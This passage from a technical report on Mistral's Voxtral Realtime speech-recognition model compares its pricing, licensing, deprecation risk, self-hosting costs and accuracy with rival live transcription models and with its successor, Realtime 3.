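| A long meeting | 3 hours | $1.08 |
| A doctor's consultations, 5 hours a day for 22 days | 110 hours | $39.60 |
| One stream running nonstop for 30 days | 720 hours | $259.20 |

Mistral bills for audio input, so customers probably pay for silence as well as speech. The live model doesn't label speakers, and a common workaround is to send the operator's and the caller's audio as two separate streams. Each stream is silent while the other person talks, but together they cost $0.72 per hour of conversation. Mistral's caption program also doubles the price, because it runs a fast and a slow session on the same audio. Transcribing a meeting live and then sending the recording to V2 for speaker labels costs $0.54 an hour, because V2 is half the price of the live model.

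Customers who want to control the region where Mistral processes their data may pay more. In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Pricing* listed "Enterprise APIs" with this control at 75% above the list price, but only for "select APIs", which it did not list. If Voxtral Realtime is one of them, an hour of audio costs $0.63 at the higher rate.

Mistral's claims about low prices all concern V2. In its launch announcement, Mistral AI wrote that V2 matches the quality of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 at a fifth of the cost, which implies a price of about $0.015 per minute for Scribe. It made no such comparison for Voxtral Realtime. Le Recul (2026), a French site that reviews AI products, found ElevenLabs charging $0.08 per minute for voice agents in October 2026, but that service also produces the spoken replies, so its price isn't comparable to the $0.006 for transcription alone.

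Comparing live services requires converting every price to the same unit and checking what each service bills for. A service that bills for the time a connection stays open can cost more than its price per minute suggests, and speaker labels may cost extra. Small price differences matter less than they seem to. For an operator on the phone 176 hours a month, a rival that charges $0.002 less per minute saves about $21 a month, and the cost of correcting a few extra errors could easily cancel that saving.

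### Is the model still on sale?

Mistral AI's *Pricing* still listed the live model at $0.006 on 23 October 2026. It did not yet include the Voxtral 3 models released three days earlier, so it may have been slightly out of date.

Mistral is likely to issue a retirement notice for Voxtral Realtime. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, the company announces a model's deprecation as soon as a replacement is available, even if the replacement is only in Public Preview. The successor, Realtime 3, has been in Public Preview since 20 October. It costs $0.008 per minute and has no downloadable weights. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026) already lists a deprecation date of 31 October 2026 for V2. Mistral's current audio documentation covers Voxtral 3 and refers users of the older models to a migration guide.

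Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) had no notice for Voxtral Realtime in mid-November, but it had none for V2 either, so the lack of a notice is weak evidence that the live model is safe.

Deprecated models keep working until their retirement date, and the policy promises six months' notice for models in general availability. If Mistral had deprecated the live model together with V2, customers would have until about the end of April 2027. Mistral has often given less time than that:

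| Model | Deprecated | Retired | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6 November 2025 | 30 November 2025 | 24 days |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 22 May 2026 | 31 August 2026 | About 3 months |
| OCR 4.0 (reads text in documents) | 29 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 1 day |

The first two rows come from ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, which tracks such dates, and the third comes from Mistral's changelog. Some of these cases may predate the current policy. Even so, a company that depends on the API should test a replacement before the notice arrives, because requests to a retired model fail.

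Customers should also request the model by its full name, `voxtral-mini-transcribe-realtime-2602`. Mistral warns that general names, such as those ending in `-latest`, switch automatically to newer models, which can change the behaviour and the price.

Retiring a model from the API does not affect its weights. Mistral stopped hosting Mistral 7B, an early text model, in March 2025, but its weights are still available under the same licence, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Many copies of Voxtral Realtime are already in circulation. Mistral's *Voxtral* collection on Hugging Face showed 1.19 million downloads for it in May 2026, though automated systems can inflate such counts by fetching the same files repeatedly.

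### When is renting a GPU cheaper?

The break-even point is easy to calculate if the GPU is busy all the time:

simultaneous streams needed = hourly price of the GPU ÷ $0.36

CloudPrice, a site that tracks cloud prices, lists Amazon's g5g.xlarge machine at $0.42 an hour. It has an Nvidia T4g with 16 GB of memory, the minimum for the model. The API costs $0.36 an hour per stream, so renting the machine is cheaper for two or more simultaneous streams. Over 30 days of continuous use, the machine costs $302.40, compared with $259.20 for one API stream and $518.40 for two.

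The more a GPU costs, the more streams it takes to break even: three at $1 an hour, six at $2 and 12 at $4.

The cheap machine may not be able to run Voxtral Realtime. CloudPrice estimates the memory requirement from the number of parameters rather than from a test, and calls the result guidance. Its entry also wrongly lists the model's input as text instead of audio. The T4g, the machine's Nvidia chip, has no hardware support for BF16, the number format of Mistral's weights, so the operator would have to convert them to another format. The machine's Arm processor also can't run software packages built for the more common x86 chips.

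#### Idle hours and staff

The formula leaves out idle time. Suppose an office needs transcription for eight hours on 22 days, or 176 hours a month, but rents the GPU for all 720. Each stream would then cost only $63.36 a month through the API, so the office would need more streams to break even on the rental.

Staff time can cost more than the machine. If someone spends five hours a month on updates, restarts and faults, at $60 an hour, that adds $300, enough to buy 833 hours of transcription from Mistral. With this illustrative figure, the number of simultaneous streams at which renting becomes cheaper is:

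| | Machine only | Machine and staff |
|---|---|---|
| In use all month | 2 | 3 |
| In use 176 hours, rented all month | 5 | 10 |

Switching the machine off at night brings the first figure in the bottom row back to two. It does nothing about the staff.

Memory may rule out the larger numbers of speakers. By the earlier estimate, a 16 GB card has room for three speakers, however long they talk. Five fit only if each session lasts under about seven minutes, and ten only if each lasts under about three. That could work for short support calls, but a company that transcribes long meetings would need a larger GPU, which raises the break-even point again. There is no published figure for streams per GPU, so a buyer should measure it before signing a long rental contract.

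A contact centre that averages six simultaneous calls may have 20 at the busiest time of day, and it needs enough GPUs to handle all 20, while the API bills only for the calls that take place. Adding a second machine as a backup doubles the rent.

Transcription costs much less for someone who already owns a suitable computer. If a laptop draws 50 watts while transcribing and electricity costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, an hour of transcription uses 1.5 cents of electricity. Buying a computer only for transcription rarely makes sense, since the price of a $2,000 laptop would buy 5,556 hours of the API, enough for more than ten years at two hours per working day. Organisations that run the model locally usually do so for reasons other than cost, such as keeping their audio private.

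### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the licensed work, including commercially, without paying. The permission is worldwide, and the licensor cannot withdraw it from people who keep to the terms.

The licence also lets users use, without payment, any Mistral patent that the model, as released, necessarily uses. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent loses this permission. The licence does not cover other companies' patents, because Mistral has no right to license them.

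Suppose a company trains the model further on recordings of lawyers dictating letters, then sells a dictation program that contains the new weights. It has to:

- include a copy of the licence
- keep Mistral's copyright and attribution notices, including the contents of a NOTICE file if there is one
- state in the files it changed that it changed them

The company does not have to publish its weights or recordings, and it can sell its changes under its own terms. If it keeps the model on its server and sends customers only the text, the three duties above do not apply, because it is not distributing the model. In either case, it may not use Mistral's name as a brand, but it can state where the model came from.

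The licence offers no warranty and excludes most liability. If a transcript contains a wrong drug name and a hospital misses the error, the hospital can't rely on the licence to make a claim against Mistral.

Programs that run the model have their own licences. The C program by antirez, for example, uses the MIT licence, so a product that includes both the program and the weights has to include both sets of notices.

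The licence for Voxtral Realtime does not cover Mistral's other speech models. In August 2026, Mistral's price list labelled both Voxtral Realtime and Voxtral TTS, which turns text into speech, as "Open". The October version listed Voxtral TTS under CC BY-NC 4.0. That licence forbids commercial use, so a company building a voice agent could run Voxtral Realtime on its own servers but would need different terms for Voxtral TTS.

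### The extra sentence in the model card

Below the licence, Mistral's model card adds that users must not use the model in a way that "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates any third party's rights". Apache 2.0 has no such rule. The card does not make clear whether this is a condition of the licence or only a reminder that other laws apply.

The sentence changes nothing if it is only a reminder. But if it is a condition of the licence, someone who violates another person's rights while using the model also breaks the agreement with Mistral and could lose permission to use the model. The sentence gives intellectual property only as an example, so it could also cover privacy. Secretly recording and transcribing a conversation might then violate the licence as well as the law.

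The sentence could also matter if a rights holder claimed that Mistral had trained the model on protected recordings without permission. Mistral has not disclosed the training data, so users can't assess that risk, yet the sentence appears to make them responsible for lawful use. Apache 2.0 alone doesn't guarantee that a work is free of such claims either, so the practical difference is probably small. A careful company should still treat the sentence as binding, which would barely restrict an honest user. A company that plans to redistribute the model should ask its lawyers whether to pass the sentence on to its customers.

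### Why open weights are not open source

Mistral calls the model "open-weights" in its announcement, which is accurate, and "open-source" in the model card, which is doubtful. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer also has to supply what people need in order to modify it:

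| Requirement | Voxtral Realtime |
|---|---|
| The parameters, under open terms | Released |
| The code for running the model | Available in vLLM and other programs |
| The code for training it and preparing the data | Not released |
| Detailed information about the training data | Not released |

The definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, a compromise that some free-software advocates considered too weak. The information must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can get the parts that are available. A description such as "a large-scale dataset in 13 languages" gives far too little detail, so Voxtral Realtime does not meet the definition.

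Many users won't notice the difference, because they can run the model, compress it and train it further, as Zheng did for English. But they can't check whether the training data included the public test sets. They also can't find out why the model does so much worse in Arabic at short delays, or rebuild it with better recordings.

At launch, the code for running the model was public, but it was part of vLLM, a large server project. A developer who wanted to move the model to another platform had to find the relevant parts there. antirez complained that the lack of a simple reference program "limits the model's actual reach". antirez's Python version needs little more than PyTorch (a standard machine learning library) and a few audio tools.

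Mistral's model card now includes instructions for running the model in the Transformers library, from version 5.2.0, although an older sentence still describes vLLM as the only supported software and invites volunteers to add others. Transformers support answers much of the complaint, since developers can load the model in a few lines of Python without running a server. It doesn't fully meet antirez's request, because the code is again part of a large library and the card's example transcribes a finished recording instead of a live stream. Mistral also links to community versions in C, Rust and Apple's MLX, but labels them "untested".

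## How does it compare with other live transcription models?

Ten months after its release, Voxtral Realtime still appears to be Mistral's newest open-weight model for live transcription. Its successor, Realtime 3, covers more languages, but Mistral sells it only as a closed product. Among other open models, Nvidia's Nemotron Streaming is much smaller but limited to English, and Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming adds speaker labels. Nobody appears to have tested all of these models on the same live audio, so their published error rates can't be used to rank them.

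### What tests outside Mistral show

Outside tests in English gave results broadly similar to Mistral's. At the 480-millisecond setting, Zheng measured an average error rate of 8.31% on eight collections, close to Mistral's 8.47% on ten. In Omi's medical test, Voxtral Realtime was almost level with Whisper large-v3, which supports the claim that the two models are on par in English. Neither test covers the other 12 languages, where Mistral's claims are weaker.

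Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard publicly ranks speech recognisers by word error rate. According to a secondary site, Voxtral Realtime averaged 7.7% in May 2026 and ranked 40th out of 52. The ranking favours offline models because each model receives complete recordings. An offline model can use the whole sentence, while Voxtral Realtime's encoder still uses only past audio.

The order can change completely when the sound arrives in pieces. Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, tested models on eight English collections, first with the leaderboard's method and then in live or chunked use:

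| Model | Complete recordings | Sound in pieces | Delay | Speed on a server processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (Alibaba) | 5.90% | 10.45% | 2.4 s | 0.49 times real time |
| Parakeet 0.6B (Nvidia) | 6.32% | 12.83% | 2.4 s | 1.38 times |
| Nemotron Streaming (Nvidia) | 7.07% | 7.28% | 0.56 s | 2.46 times |
| Canary 1B (Nvidia) | 7.15% | 12.45% | 4.8 s | 2.93 times |

Qwen3-ASR drops from first place to second, with 77% more errors than before, and is too slow for live use on that processor. Nemotron, the only one of the four built for streaming, loses almost no accuracy. Chunking can work better than it does in the table. In the best of 18 configurations, Parakeet had an error rate of 9.22%, though this was still 46% higher than with complete recordings.

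#### Failures that an average can hide

Mansoor and colleagues streamed their recordings to eleven systems in real time. On English dictation in a quiet room, Zoom's service and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered dictation, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's service left out more than a quarter of the words. The whispered test had only 16 messages, all from one speaker, but in a second test with 107 speakers, the systems also differed greatly in how many whispered words they left out.

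Recordings that switch language caused even bigger losses. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted Whisper lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%.

The test did not include Voxtral Realtime, so its behaviour in these situations is unknown. Mansoor and colleagues have published their English recordings, correct transcripts and test program, so a developer could find out fairly easily.

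#### Why scores from different tests don't mix

A model's error rate can vary widely from one test to another. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime had an error rate of 7.33% on Mistral's short English recordings and 12.8% on the quiet dictation used by Mansoor and colleagues. *VIBEVOICE-ASR-STREAMING Technical Report* (Tu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 22.75% for the same model on English conversations.

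The kind of speech explains some of this, and so does the way each test was run and scored. Mansoor and colleagues counted "seven" as an error where the correct text had "7". Their reference was the text the speaker meant to send, so fillers and false starts also counted as errors. Scribe includes these by default, and switching that off cut its error rate on the quiet dictation from 12.8% to 5.1%. Tu and colleagues sent audio to every service in 2.9-second pieces to match their own model. This may not suit services designed for a steadier stream.

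### Open alternatives

These four models all have downloadable weights:

| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Languages | Wait built into the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 4.4 billion | 8.9 GB | 13 | 80 ms to 2.4 s after each word |
| Nemotron Streaming | 0.6 billion | 2.47 GB, or as little as 0.67 GB compressed | English | Chunks of 80 ms or more |
| VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming | 1.5 or 7 billion | At least 3 or 14 GB at two bytes per parameter | 10 tested | 2.0 s on average |
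| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2 billion | 4.7 GB | 30 | 2.4 s chunks in the test above |

Qwen3-ASR has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Voxtral Realtime, according to *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026). A company should check the licence terms for Nemotron and VibeVoice before building either into a product.

Bartlett also recommends IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC for a voice assistant on a home computer. It has 470 million parameters, takes up less than 1 GB, covers seven languages and is licensed under Apache 2.0. Bartlett took these details from the model's own page and did not test the model's accuracy or speed. An NC version covers only English and can't be used commercially.

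#### Nemotron for English on a smaller computer

Banfic and colleagues at Microsoft wanted a live English recogniser that fits in about 1 GB and needs no GPU. Voxtral Realtime is too large, as even its four-bit version takes 2.5 GB. They chose Nemotron, rewrote the software that runs it and compressed the weights. Their recommended four-bit version makes about 13% more errors than the original, with an average error rate of 8.20% compared with 7.28%.

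The compression method may partly explain why TrevorJS's four-bit version of Voxtral Realtime appeared to lose much more accuracy. Simple rounding divides the range between the smallest and largest weights in a group of 32 into 15 equal steps. K-quant, the method Banfic and colleagues recommend, then adjusts the size and position of the steps to bring the restored weights as close as possible to the originals, with more emphasis on large weights. TrevorJS's format stores only a scale for each group, so it can't shift the steps. Someone could try k-quant on Voxtral Realtime without retraining it.

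The claim that Nemotron runs "comfortably faster than real-time on CPU" is based on a test with 32 cores of an AMD server processor, where the uncompressed model ran at 2.46 times the speed of speech. An old laptop has far less computing power, so the result does not show that the model would keep up with speech on one.

Its delay of 0.56 seconds also differs from Voxtral Realtime's 480 milliseconds. Nemotron collects 560 milliseconds of sound and then processes it all at once. A word that ends at the start of a chunk waits the full time and one that ends just before the chunk is complete waits hardly at all, so the average is 280 milliseconds. Computing adds another 0.23 seconds on the server processor:

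0.56 s ÷ 2.46 = 0.23 s

The model could therefore start writing a word about half a second after the word ends, on average, although a transducer may also delay a word until the next chunk. Voxtral Realtime waits at least 480 milliseconds after every word, not counting computing time.

Nemotron's accuracy also depends on how much earlier audio it keeps. With 0.56-second chunks, cutting this history from 5.6 seconds to 1.12 raised the average error rate from 7.28% to 8.51%. Doubling the chunk length to 1.12 seconds, with 2.24 seconds of history, gave 7.46%, so a longer delay did not make up for the shorter history. This effect can be missed if models are compared only by delay.

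Nemotron stays fairly accurate at very short delays. Its error rate is 8.04% with 160-millisecond chunks and 8.91% with 80-millisecond chunks, and the second figure is 22% higher than its rate with 560-millisecond chunks. In Zheng's test, Voxtral Realtime made 52% more errors at a delay of 80 milliseconds than at 480. The two models' delays aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, but Nemotron is worth trying for English commands that need a fast response.

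Only a few tests include both Voxtral Realtime and Nemotron. Voxtral Realtime did better on Mistral's short English recordings and on the drug names in Omi's medical test, although Nemotron had a slightly lower overall error rate in Omi's test. Voxtral Realtime looks safer for specialised terms, but Nemotron may be good enough for everyday English.

#### VibeVoice for conversations with several people

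VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming labels speakers as it transcribes, which Voxtral Realtime cannot do. It also accepts a list of names and technical terms before the session starts.

The model receives 22 frames of sound, or 2.9 seconds, followed by a brief look ahead at the next four frames. It then writes everything said in the chunk, with labels such as "Speaker 1", and moves on to the next chunk. Each frame lasts 133 milliseconds, so the average wait is half a chunk plus the look-ahead:

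22 × 0.133 s ÷ 2 + 4 × 0.133 s = 2.0 s

This matches the 2.00-second latency that Tu and colleagues report, so their figure probably excludes computing time. Words at the start of a chunk are delayed by almost 3.5 seconds, which is acceptable for meeting notes but slow for a voice agent.

The researchers tested VibeVoice's speaker labels by joining all the words it assigned to each person and comparing them with what that person said, so a correct word under the wrong name counts as an error. On English conversations, this error rate was 11.99% for the 7-billion-parameter version of VibeVoice and 23.02% for Microsoft's commercial Azure service. VibeVoice's word error rate without labels was 8.44%, so wrong labels and similar mistakes added about 3.6 points. They added 14 points in Korean, where the labels are much less reliable.

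VibeVoice also did well on ordinary transcription. Its average error rate was 24.66%, just below the 25.23% of Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live. VibeVoice's overall lead comes from its results on meetings, while Gemini had fewer errors in seven of the nine languages in the conversation test. The researchers trained VibeVoice on data from some of the test collections. They excluded the test recordings themselves, but the training may have helped VibeVoice with the style of speech in those collections.

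The main drawback of the released VibeVoice models is that they only handle sessions of up to eight minutes. VibeVoice keeps all the earlier sound and text so that it can give a returning speaker the same label, and its memory use therefore grows with the session. Voxtral Realtime discards old positions and can continue for much longer. An hour-long meeting would need eight VibeVoice sessions, and the application would have to work out whether "Speaker 1" is the same person in each.

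Voxtral Realtime also supports Arabic, Dutch and Hindi, which Tu and colleagues did not include in training or testing.

#### Text that improves after the speaker stops

Another approach is to show a quick draft and correct it later. Alibaba's September 2026 live system does this (Qwen-Audio ASR Team, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, 2026). A streaming model writes provisional text while someone is speaking. At the end of each utterance, a larger model processes all the audio again and replaces the draft.

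Voxtral Realtime never revises a word after outputting it, but a developer could add corrections by sending each finished utterance to an offline model. This would suit dictation or meeting notes, where nobody acts on the draft immediately. A voice agent would have to wait for the corrected text or risk responding to the wrong words.

### What does Realtime 3 change?

Realtime 3 has much the same design as the February model. It keeps the causal encoder and adaptive RMS normalisation, as Mistral AI explains in its technical article of 1 December 2026. The range of delays is also unchanged, according to Mistral AI's documentation.

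The live model now supports more than 40 languages, up from 13, according to TrustList, a software directory that attributes the figure to Mistral. The offline Voxtral 3 models support 53, so customers may want to check that the live model covers the language they need.

The other main addition is end-of-turn detection. According to Le Recul, a separate output of the model predicts whether the speaker has finished, based on both the sound and the meaning of the sentence.

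In an example from Mistral AI's October announcement, a caller gives a reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187". A detector that relies on a short silence could end the turn after "4402" and send the wrong number to the booking system. A detector that also uses the meaning of the words can treat the number as unfinished, though it can still make mistakes.

KIberblick reports that Mistral puts the delay of Realtime 3 at under 500 milliseconds. If this is again the target delay, users will wait longer than that for the text, as they do with the February model.

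#### Is it more accurate?

The accuracy figures in the October announcement are for the offline models. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 has an average error rate of about 4.5% on FLEURS across 45 languages, compared with about 15% for Whisper large-v3. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 has a bidirectional encoder and receives complete recordings, so its score cannot be used as an estimate of Realtime 3's.

Realtime 3 may not share all the improvements in the family, so a hospital can't assume it is better with drug names. Mistral found that starting from a larger text model helps with the names of medicines, places and well-known people. Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 starts from the much larger Mistral Small 4, but the Mini models start from Ministral 3B, the same text model as in February.

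Le Recul compared Mistral's claims for Voxtral 3 with measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It concluded that the progress is real, but that several of Mistral's claimed first places are less clear in the full charts. A customer choosing between the two live models should run both on the same recordings at the same delay.

#### What the new family costs

These are the October 2026 prices for transcription and voice agents:

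| Product | Use | Per minute | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | Recordings | $0.0035 | $0.21 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Recordings, with higher accuracy | $0.004 | $0.24 |
| Realtime 3 | Live audio | $0.008 | $0.48 |
| Voice agent with Mistral Small 4 | Whole conversations | $0.04 | $2.40 |
| Voice agent with a larger model | Whole conversations | $0.08 | $4.80 |

Realtime 3 costs a third more than the February model. For the doctor with 110 hours of consultations a month, the bill would rise from $39.60 to $52.80. In its December article, Mistral AI gives a lower price of $0.003 for Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, so customers should check the current price list.

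Processing in the EU may cost extra. According to KIberblick, Mistral charges 1.1 times the list price at its EU address. But the documentation refers to prices per token, and it is unclear whether the surcharge applies to audio billed by the minute. If it does, an hour of Realtime 3 costs about $0.53.

The family also includes Voxtral TTS 3, which reads text aloud for $13 per million characters. Mistral's voice agent combines it with Realtime 3 and a language model, using software based on LiveKit. Developers can replace any of the three models, for example by using another company's language model with Mistral's live transcription.

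The offline models may be the most useful part of the release for teams that label speakers after a meeting. On Mistral's tests with several speakers, the error rate that also counts wrong speaker labels fell from 30.9% for V2 to 18.6% for Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3. A team could keep using the February model for live captions and switch only the model that labels speakers afterward.

### Can you run Realtime 3 on your own computer?

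You cannot download Realtime 3 and run it freely. In late October, Le Recul checked the licences in Mistral's documentation and found that none of the four Voxtral 3 models could be downloaded. KIberblick and Bartlett also found no Voxtral 3 weights on Hugging Face.

Le Recul calls Voxtral 3 the first Voxtral generation without any open model. That is more accurate than Bartlett's claim that every earlier Voxtral was open, because V2 was closed.

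Mistral offers "self-deployment" for models whose weights are not public. Customers must arrange this through Mistral's sales team, and can then run the models on their own servers or in a private cloud. This can keep the audio inside the organisation, just as open weights can. But customers need Mistral's agreement first, and the terms determine the price, whether they may train the model further and what happens when the contract ends. Voxtral Realtime's Apache 2.0 licence already settles these points, so users don't need to ask Mistral.

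In May 2026, Mistral's *Voxtral* collection on Hugging Face contained four models, and only Voxtral Realtime was for live transcription. Checks in October found no newer live model. In the summary of its December article, Mistral announces the release of its software for standardising text before scoring, but does not announce the release of any model weights. Voxtral Realtime, released in February, therefore still appears to be the company's newest open-weight model for live transcription.

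The Voxtral 3 models are in Public Preview, which KIberblick considers fine for a prototype but not for a promise to customers, since prices and model names could still change. Mistral's documentation already uses Realtime 3 in its live transcription example, so new API customers are likely to start with it.

### Which model suits which job?

**Private transcription in several languages** is the best reason to choose the February model. It suits an organisation that wants to keep audio on its own machines without negotiating a contract, has a suitable GPU, and finds the model accurate enough in its language at the delay it needs. The case for it is strongest for English, Spanish and Italian, and weakest for Arabic at short delays.

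The February model also suits **a product that has to stay the same for years**, because a company can keep a copy of the weights, test one version thoroughly and continue using it after Mistral retires the API.

Nemotron is the better starting point for **English on a computer without a powerful GPU**. Developers should measure its speed on the slowest machine they plan to support, and separately check how accurately it transcribes names and technical terms.

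VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming suits short meetings with several speakers, if a two-second delay is acceptable. For longer meetings, it is simpler to add speaker labels from the recording afterwards.

For **a voice agent that can use a cloud service**, Realtime 3 is the more natural Mistral model to try because it detects the end of a turn and supports more languages. The extra $0.12 an hour is small compared with the work of building a good end-of-turn detector. If an agent already works well with the February model, there is little reason to switch before Mistral sets a retirement date for that model, unless a test shows that Realtime 3 makes fewer errors.

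If nobody needs the text until the speaker has finished, an offline model is usually the better choice. Mistral's offline models also cost less per minute than either of its live ones.
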